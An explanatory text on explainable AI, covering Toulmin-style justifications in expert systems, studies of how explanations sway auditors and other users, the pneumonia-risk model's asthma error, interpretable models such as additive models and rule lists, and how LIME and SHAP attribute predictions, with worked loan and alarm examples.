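- **Data:** customers now take 75 days to pay, up from 45 last year, and the allowance has not changed.
- **Warrant:** when customers pay more slowly and the allowance stays the same, it is probably too low.
- **Backing:** the longer a bill goes unpaid, the more likely it is that the customer cannot pay it, as past collection records show.

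The data are the facts of the case, which Toulmin called "what we have to go on" (quoted in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, 2016). The warrant justifies the step from those facts to the claim, and the backing is the reason to trust the warrant. Toulmin's model also includes a qualifier, which indicates how strongly the data support the claim ("probably" in this example), and a rebuttal, which gives circumstances in which the claim would fail. For example, the customers might be public hospitals that pay late but always pay.

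Separating the parts of an argument makes it easier to locate a disagreement. *GroundWork* (2026), which uses Toulmin's model to connect human reasoning with that of language models, points out that someone can accept the evidence and still question the warrant. An auditor might agree that customers are paying later but doubt that this helps much in predicting whether they will eventually pay.

A trace would be of little use to that auditor. It would print the two payment times, the unchanged allowance and the rule that links them to the conclusion, but the auditor already has the figures and doesn't believe the rule. A justification supplies the missing backing for the rule. A strategy explanation might add that the program examined unpaid bills before stock because they were the larger sum. That fits Toulmin's layout least well, because it describes how the program looked for an argument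 and doesn't support the one it found. The theory therefore correctly predicts that justification will be the most persuasive of the three.

The same theory gives a reason not to generalize the result to other kinds of work. *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof* notes that acceptable backing depends heavily on the field. Mathematicians back a warrant with axioms, while an auditor might accept collection records or an accounting standard. A justification that satisfies auditors may therefore not persuade an engineer.

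Some developers have based explanations directly on Toulmin's model of argument. *Medical Arguments in an Automated Health Care System*, by Shankar, Tu and Musen, describes WOZ, a program that justifies the conclusions of a clinical advice system and uses the model's parts to decide what to include.

### Later studies of acceptance

Other researchers soon found similar effects. A dissertation from the same period, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, reports that whether a system gave justifications affected most of what users thought of it. This included their ratings of how easy it was to use, although the justifications had not changed its ease of use. The dissertation suggests that user acceptance may depend on justification. But if people rate a program as easier to use because it gives reasons, they may also think its advice is better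 than the reasons warrant.

Arnold, Clark and colleagues built a prototype with an explanation facility for highly complex decisions, described in *Explanation provision and use in an intelligent decision aid* (2004). The team later ran the largest of these experiments, giving a fully functioning system to 146 insolvency professionals, who deal with companies that cannot pay their debts. Sixty-four were partners or managers, and 82 were more junior. Participants were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available.

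The team's system offered explanations at two points. Feedforward explanations appeared while the user was entering information and described in general how the pieces of evidence were related. Feedback explanations appeared after the recommendation. Junior staff used more feedforward explanations, and senior staff used more feedback explanations. The more feedback explanations the senior staff used, the more closely they followed the recommendation. Users chose how many explanations to open, however, so this could be partly because people already inclined to agree looked for support.

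This result also appears to conflict with Nah and Benbasat (2004), who found in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context* that experts were more critical than novices in their own field and harder for a system to persuade. The two results could both hold if experts resist a bare recommendation but accept an argument they have asked for. That would be reasonable if the argument were good, but neither result shows that it was.

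The wording of an explanation also matters. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system), Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast for the next period and a justification of it. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but the justifications were either long or short and either confident or tentative. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance by how close these were to the originals. When the original forecast was a range, students accepted it more if the justification was long and confident.

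A longer justification may deserve more weight if it contains more information, and Gönül and colleagues found that explanations with a higher information value were more effective. Confident wording is harder to defend as a reason for giving a justification more weight, because removing the word "perhaps" from an explanation does not make the forecast more accurate.

In their 1999 review of the field, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people want explanations when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to take part in solving the problem. They recommend showing explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, because people will not use an explanation that takes too much effort to reach. The dissertation on justification suggests that even having to press a single key can affect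 whether someone looks at an explanation.

In their review, Gregor and Benbasat also connect these practical points with Toulmin. They argue that explanations which justify the knowledge they offer should be more persuasive and lead to more trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. They treat these effects as benefits, which they are when the system's advice is good.

### The explanation effect

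An explanation might also raise belief through the explanation effect. Psychologists have found that considering an explanation for an outcome makes the outcome seem more likely. Someone who spends a minute thinking of reasons why a company's allowance might be adequate may become more confident that it is, without having learned anything new.

This is a particular worry in auditing, where clients depend on the auditor's scepticism. Mueller and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Laurie Swinney gave 41 professional auditors the printed output of a real expert system that judged whether enough money was reserved against bad loans. Swinney compared how the system's explanations and ones the auditors wrote themselves affected agreement with the system's conclusion. The concern was that a favourable conclusion would make the auditors less sceptical and the audit less effective. An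 explanation facility installed to help auditors review the program's advice critically might lead them to agree with it more often.

The explanation effect could also explain Ye and Johnson's result. On Toulmin's model, the auditors' belief rose because the justification filled a gap in the argument, but it may instead have risen because reading a causal story made the conclusion easier to imagine. Both accounts predict a higher rating after a good justification. Testing a poor justification would distinguish them, since a critical reader should reject bad backing, whereas the explanation effect might raise belief anyway. Ye and Johnson compared types of explanation rather than good and bad justifications, so their result fits either account.

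Auditors may also follow a system for reasons that have little to do with whether they believe it. Swinney (1999), in *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output*, starts from the fact that auditors answer to their firms. People who answer to superiors often choose a judgement they are reasonably confident those superiors will accept. Such an auditor would find a printed justification useful because it could go in the file.

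### When the advice is wrong

Ye and Johnson varied the explanations and measured how much the auditors believed the advice. Arnold's team measured adherence to the advice, and Gönül and colleagues measured how far students departed from a fixed set of forecasts. The three studies provide evidence about acceptance, but because none of them varied whether the advice was correct, they cannot show whether an explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

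Still, if a program is clearly better than the person using it, anything that raises acceptance will probably improve decisions. Gönül and colleagues cite work in which people kept ignoring good advice from forecasting software even when they had money at stake and could see that it was outperforming them. Giboney, Brown and colleagues, in *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations*, make a similar complaint about detecting lies (for instance at borders), a task people get right only about half the time.

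Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. Unlike lenders, who learn which borrowers repaid, auditors can rarely find out whether a conclusion was right. A persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion would do the most damage in such fields, because nobody would discover the error soon enough to stop trusting the program.

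*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) directly tested how people respond to wrong advice. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the system's incorrect advice every time, and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead. Better arguments would not have protected people who weren't reading them. But the experiment compared only these two groups, so it doesn't show whether the system's explanations made matters worse.

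Part of the trust may come from the source of the advice. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports an earlier experiment in which 84 people considered expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if-then rules. A trace in MYCIN's style may therefore reassure people by its appearance alone.

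Shallow reading can also lead auditors to distrust an algorithm. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that when an explanation was less specific, auditors had less to think through, and their judgements showed signs of aversion to the algorithm. Auditors who can't engage with an argument may rely on their existing feelings about computers, which could make them too trusting or too suspicious.

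What people need is an idea of when the program is likely to be wrong. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, used a simple probability analysis to show that a fallible aid's usefulness depends heavily on this ability. Without it, considering the advice but not always accepting it is counterproductive. Take an invented program that is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an auditor who, working alone, is right in 70:

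- If the auditor always follows the program, 80 decisions are right.
- If the auditor overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random, about 78 are right: 64 of the 80 where the program decides, and 14 of the other 20.
- If the auditor overrides it in 20 cases where the program is weak and would have got only 8 right, 86 are right, provided that the auditor still gets 14 of those 20.

An explanation that only persuades the auditor to stop overriding the program raises the total from 78 to 80, while one that also shows where the program is weak raises it to 86. Before-and-after ratings of belief cannot distinguish the two kinds of explanation, and a modest rise in accuracy might not either.

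This affects how to read the studies of the period that did measure performance. In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, Mao had 26 professionals and 29 accounting students work on a financial analysis with one of two systems. Both contained the same information, but one presented its explanations with clickable links and the other as ordinary text. The links significantly improved the accuracy of decisions. They also led both professionals and students to open more of the deep explanations, which gave the knowledge behind the advice, and about 37 per cent of those requests came while the user was making a judgement. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for justification than a rise in belief, but if the system's advice was mostly right, people could have become more accurate just by following it more often.

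*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) similarly found that people who made more use of explanations solved problems better. Again, the users chose how much to read, and more able or more careful people may both read more explanations and solve problems better.

Advice that is occasionally wrong can do more harm than good. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study by Tsai and colleagues of physicians who read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Correct advice from a computer made the physicians more accurate, but when the advice was wrong they did far worse than with no help. To test whether a justification prevents this, researchers have to give people both right and wrong advice, with and without the justification. Some later did this with learned models.

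## A pneumonia-risk model that can be read directly

The auditors in these experiments could judge a program's advice only one case at a time. If a model is simple enough to read in full, people can look for mistakes in it before anyone uses it.

In the mid-1990s a group of American researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and safer for low-risk patients. Some of the programs learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this pattern in the records was real. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied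 on the prediction would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

### How the researchers found the asthma rule

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. They used each method to train a model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. Each model picked out a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the percentage of those patients who had died. For shares between 10 and 60 per cent, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The models differed far more in size; one used nine facts about the patient and ten adjustable numbers, while the neural network used all 46 facts and about 600 adjustable numbers.

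One of the eight methods learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. The asthma rule is in neither paper and is known from the later account by Caruana and colleagues. But Caruana had worked on the 1997 study, and a new model trained on the same records in 2015 found the same pattern.

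The team assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they didn't know of. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have noticed. They therefore went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the loan formula does, and converts the total into a probability. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

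Caruana and colleagues suggest that this choice reduced accuracy considerably. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On a second set of pneumonia records, the models had to predict severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

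The full results make the loss of accuracy from using a readable model look smaller. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), logistic regression came last of eleven models, though it scored higher, 0.829, when trained on half as many patients. The researchers suspected that the way it selected its inputs caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851 and the best network 0.863, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 686 test patients.

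### A sum of curves

The 2015 model is a generalised additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. Each xj is one fact about the patient, such as age, and fj is a curve that converts it into points of risk. The model adds the points to a baseline, β0. The function g converts probabilities to a scale on which the points can be added, in this case the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A total of s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−s).

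Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Suppose a patient starts from a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which brings the total to at least −0.85 and the risk to at least 30 per cent. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age contributes −0.27, and the risk is at least 19 per cent. These figures assume that all other features of the two patients contribute zero.

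To draw the curves, the software fits many small decision trees, each using a single input, and adds them together. It repeats this on 100 random resamples of the patients and averages the results. The error bars show how much the results vary between resamples.

A sum of separate curves can't show how the effect of one input depends on another, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs, written fij(xi, xj). They fitted the single curves first, ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how much each reduced the remaining errors, and kept ten. Each pair appears as a coloured map instead of a curve. The map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest adults, perhaps because they have childhood cancers that doctors could not cure.

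The team also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The AUC scores were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

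The last two models combine many decision trees and are too complicated to read. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and nearly tied with the better one on hospital readmission. The table omits the 1990s neural network, but a talk on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the new model performs as well as the best of the old networks.

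### Reading and editing the curves

To read a curve, a clinician finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the corresponding points of risk on the vertical axis. The age curve is flat from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, climbs steeply to about 90 and then levels off. It also jumps slightly at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The curve drops after 100, but the drop is probably due to chance because the data include so few patients that old.

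The heart-rate curve revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. It shows high risk at very low and very high rates and nothing in between, because the hospitals' database had stored normal values as zero, the same code it used for missing ones.

Asthma has only two values, so its "curve" is one number for patients who have it and another for those who don't. A clinician reading the list of terms can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk, and can delete or redraw it. Suppose the term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure) from the score of a patient who would otherwise be at the baseline. The patient's predicted risk is then 7.6 per cent. Deleting the term raises it to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 13 per cent. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average score unchanged.

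Retraining the model without the asthma column would be riskier. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the curves for related inputs. The records also include wheezing, and its curve could pick up part of the asthma pattern. A clinician would be less likely to recognise the pattern there.

In the new model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s researchers had missed. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating this before anyone used the model.

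The asthma term is a faithful explanation because it is part of the calculation, and the 56 terms together explain every prediction completely. This lets a physician tell that a low score does not justify sending an asthmatic home. The score estimates the risk for patients who receive the usual hospital care, but the decision depends on the risk without that care. Basing the decision on the score requires assuming that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption in 1997, but it clearly does not hold for asthma patients.

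Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's measured accuracy slightly. The records could not provide the correct value either, because they covered only admitted patients. A trial that sent patients home at random would have provided it but would have been unethical, so the new value has to come from a physician's judgement.

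Reading the model revealed the error because physicians already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They might have missed a mistaken curve that matched their expectations.

### Rule lists and prototypes

A rule list is a short series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

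1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS derived this rule list from data, though it looks like something a police officer might have written. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them in advance. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

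Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The comparison covers only one county, but Rudin cites other studies in which simple and complicated methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

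The list is easy to read and also easy to criticise. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences can see that the first rule counts against him only because of his age and sex. Even if the rule is statistically sound, he can object that a court should not hold someone on those grounds.

Prototype models classify a new case by its resemblance to stored examples. Rudin describes one, a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with typical parts of training photographs. It might match a bird's head, throat and feathers with those of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network scores each resemblance, adds up the weighted scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. Because the matched parts are used in the calculation, they explain the result more faithfully than a saliency map drawn afterwards. But the network also learns what counts as similar,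 and a birdwatcher can't see why it gives two throats a high similarity score.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants models like these to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated to understand. The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of those.

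Even a model that reproduces every output of another model can give a wrong explanation of them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in this data, so a model that used only those two could produce the same scores. ProPublica's model described a trend in the scores but did not show how COMPAS calculated them.

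Rudin is right about explanations that stand in for a whole model, but a narrower claim can be incomplete without being false. "You would have got the loan with no missed payments" is exactly true of the applicant who scored 1.8. Rudin replies that such explanations often leave out too much to be useful. For instance, a saliency map can highlight the same parts of a photograph as evidence for both a husky and a flute.

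Secrecy and complexity also cause practical problems. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it. Clerks make typing errors when they enter the 130 inputs. If they get one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues that readable models are usually not much less accurate than other models, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as ages and prior offences. A large loss of accuracy would weaken the case for using them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results led the team to fix errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more. Rudin's theoretical reason is that when data are limited, many different models often perform almost equally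 well, and a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. A good readable model is therefore likely to exist in many fields, but there may not be one for a particular problem, and it may be hard to find.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

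### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 24 real data sets. LightGBM, a black box that combines many decision trees, had the highest average AUC at 0.9094. The explainable boosting machine, which *FlagGAM* (2026) describes as an additive model that learns its curves from boosted trees, averaged 0.9080. The gap of 0.0014 means that LightGBM ranks one or two more pairs correctly in every thousand. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) regard an earlier comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), as strong evidence against that trade-off.

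Averages can hide larger gaps, however. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that additive models still performed worse than XGBoost, another method that combines trees. In the paper's own method, an input can have different curves under different conditions, which closed a median of 31 per cent of the gap when sorting cases into classes and 37 per cent when predicting quantities. On bicycle-rental data, allowing more elaborate conditions increased the share of the gap closed from 62 to 85 per cent, but roughly doubled the number of conditional effects a reader has to follow.

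Images and text are harder to model this way. The brightness of one pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, and that deep neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and offers prototype networks as a way to keep those gains. These networks identified birds about as accurately as the networks Rudin's colleagues built them from, but they are harder to train, and identifying birds is a much narrower task than writing a paragraph.

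A model can have readable terms but too many of them to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a determined physician could read in an afternoon, but the model for returns to hospital has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they add to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, the top terms show 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This explains one prediction well, but nobody is likely to read all 4,456 terms to find another problem like the asthma rule. Shortening a model can also make it less accurate. The two compact models proposed in the 2026 comparison on tables trailed the leaders by between 0.006 and 0.014 AUC on average, several times the gap between the additive model and LightGBM.

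None of these figures measures whether people understand the models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, object that researchers often declare a class of models interpretable and then work only on its accuracy. They ask whether all the models in such a class are equally interpretable. Billa and colleagues concede that many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement and rely on stand-ins such as the size of a decision tree.

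People may also be tempted to read the curves as showing causes. Caruana and colleagues warn against this because the curves show only correlations. A clinician who didn't know that asthma patients received intensive care could correctly see that the asthma term lowers the score, yet still conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

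## LIME and SHAP: scoring the inputs behind one prediction

A program that classifies photographs takes pixels as inputs, so it has no single term to inspect like the one for asthma. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a faulty image classifier to see whether people could find the fault from explanations of single predictions. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

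The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, all correct except for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. They then saw the same photographs with the patches that had counted most towards each prediction. Only three still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

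No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, so a few students may simply have changed their minds, but that seems unlikely to account for a rise from 12 to 25. The students rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing its explanations, unlike the auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment, who believed a program more after reading its explanations. But the students saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept trusting a good one.

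### How LIME works

The highlighted patches came from LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any classifier, because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. To explain why a photograph was labelled "wolf", it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
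3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability it gives for "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original photograph.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are visible.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. If copies with the snow greyed out get much lower probabilities, the snow gets a large positive weight. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

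In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier and L measures how badly g imitates it near x:

L = Σ πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. The closeness weight is πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance σ counts about 37 per cent as much as the original, and a copy at twice that distance about 2 per cent. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any model that uses more than K patches or words, so in practice it limits the length of the explanation.

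Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME was faithful by applying it to models whose workings they already knew. These models classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative and used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. This was a fairly easy test, since a short list of weighted words suits such models well. They point out that no selection of image patches could explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is in every patch. A weighted sum will also fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is strongly curved even close to x. LIME can measure this error, and a user who sees the figure can discount the explanation.

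The method also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism was right on 94 per cent of its test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained on cleaned-up messages scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 per cent. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier when they saw explanations of both.

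### Shapley values and the refused loan

LIME's results depend on σ and on what replaces a missing patch, and its inventors chose these by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among players who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The score of input i is

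φi = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. One can therefore compute φi by revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when i is revealed, and averaging over every order.

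Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula has three properties together:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, added to the output expected when nothing is known, equal the actual prediction.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

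Game theorists often derive the same formula from other axioms, such as symmetry, which requires equal scores for inputs that contribute equally to every combination. These axioms determine how to divide the credit for a given v, but not which v to choose.

Suppose the invented lender's average applicant earns $50,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has spent five years in the same job. The formula gives that applicant a score of 2.5 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 3.1, compared with 1.8 for the refused applicant. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the average. Low income contributes 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5, the missed payment −0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.4, and the short time in the job 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4. These add up to −1.3, the full difference between the refused applicant's score and the average applicant's.

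The contributions depend on the comparison. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, raise the problem for salaries. A loan model cannot evaluate an applicant with no salary at all, so the importance of a salary has to be measured against some other salary, and it is unclear which. Suppose the lender replaces the average applicant with someone who also earns $40,000 but has a clean record and a brand-new job, and who just passes with 2.0:

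| Input | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the applicant who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Years in the job | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Total | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Income makes the largest contribution in one column and none in the other. Time in the job changes from counting against the applicant to counting in their favour. Both columns are correct, but a lender that can choose the comparison can determine which reason comes first.

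### Estimating the scores

The loan formula has only eight subsets of inputs. The neural network for pneumonia had 46 inputs, which have about 70 trillion subsets, so SHAP has to estimate most scores. One version, Kernel SHAP, tries a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. The difference is the weighting. With M inputs, of which s are present, each combination gets the weight

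(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of M. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting every combination with these weights gives the Shapley values exactly. They also devised faster methods for particular kinds of model.

Estimating v(S) is harder, because a model usually needs a value for every input. SHAP's definition uses the average output over cases that share the known values. Since there may be few such cases, the usual shortcut is to fill in the unknown inputs from the training records as though they were independent of the known ones. This can produce an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for 30 years, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for such applicants.

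Without the shortcut, an input can receive credit even if the formula ignores it. If the lender's records include age, for example, age can receive some of the credit because older applicants tend to have been in their jobs for longer, so knowing someone's age changes their expected score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two ways of filling in missing inputs agree only when the inputs are independent. An applicant who wants to know what the formula used should presumably get the version that gives age zero, while someone who wants to know what the lender could predict from age might prefer the other.

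### How an even split hides an interaction

Suppose an alarm sounds only if it is armed and the door is open, and we score sound as 1 and silence as 0. We start with the alarm unarmed and the door closed. We can arm the alarm and then open the door, or do the reverse. In either order, the first change adds 0 and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each condition gets 0.5.

An alarm that sounds if either condition holds also gives each condition 0.5, because whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. A device that adds half a unit of sound for each condition gives the same values. Closing the door would silence the alarm that needs both conditions, make no difference to the alarm that needs only one, and halve the sound from the device. Because the Shapley values are the same in all three cases, nobody could use them to predict what closing the door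 would do.

The lender's cut-off produces an interaction of this kind. Suppose someone computes Shapley values for the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The average applicant is approved. Giving that person any two of the refused applicant's three values still leaves a score of at least 2.2, so only all three together cause a refusal. Each input therefore gets −1/3. The applicant would want to know that an average income, an average payment record or an average time in the job would have been enough on its own to get the loan, but the three equal shares don't show this.

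One fix is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-input scores cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but group scores can. In the alarm example, the pair "armed and open" would get a score of 1. But there are far more groups than inputs, so someone has to decide which groups to show.

### Heat maps and influential training examples

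Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps computed from a network's gradient. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for a label, and the software colours each pixel by the size of that effect. For the loan formula, the gradient is the same for every applicant and consists of the three weights, 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2. It ranks missed payments first, whereas SHAP ranked income first in the comparison with the average applicant.

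A gradient describes the effect of a small change from the applicant's current inputs, while SHAP accounts for the distance between the applicant and a reference. Gradients also depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of tens of thousands of dollars, the gradient for income would shrink to 0.00005, but the lender's decisions would not change.

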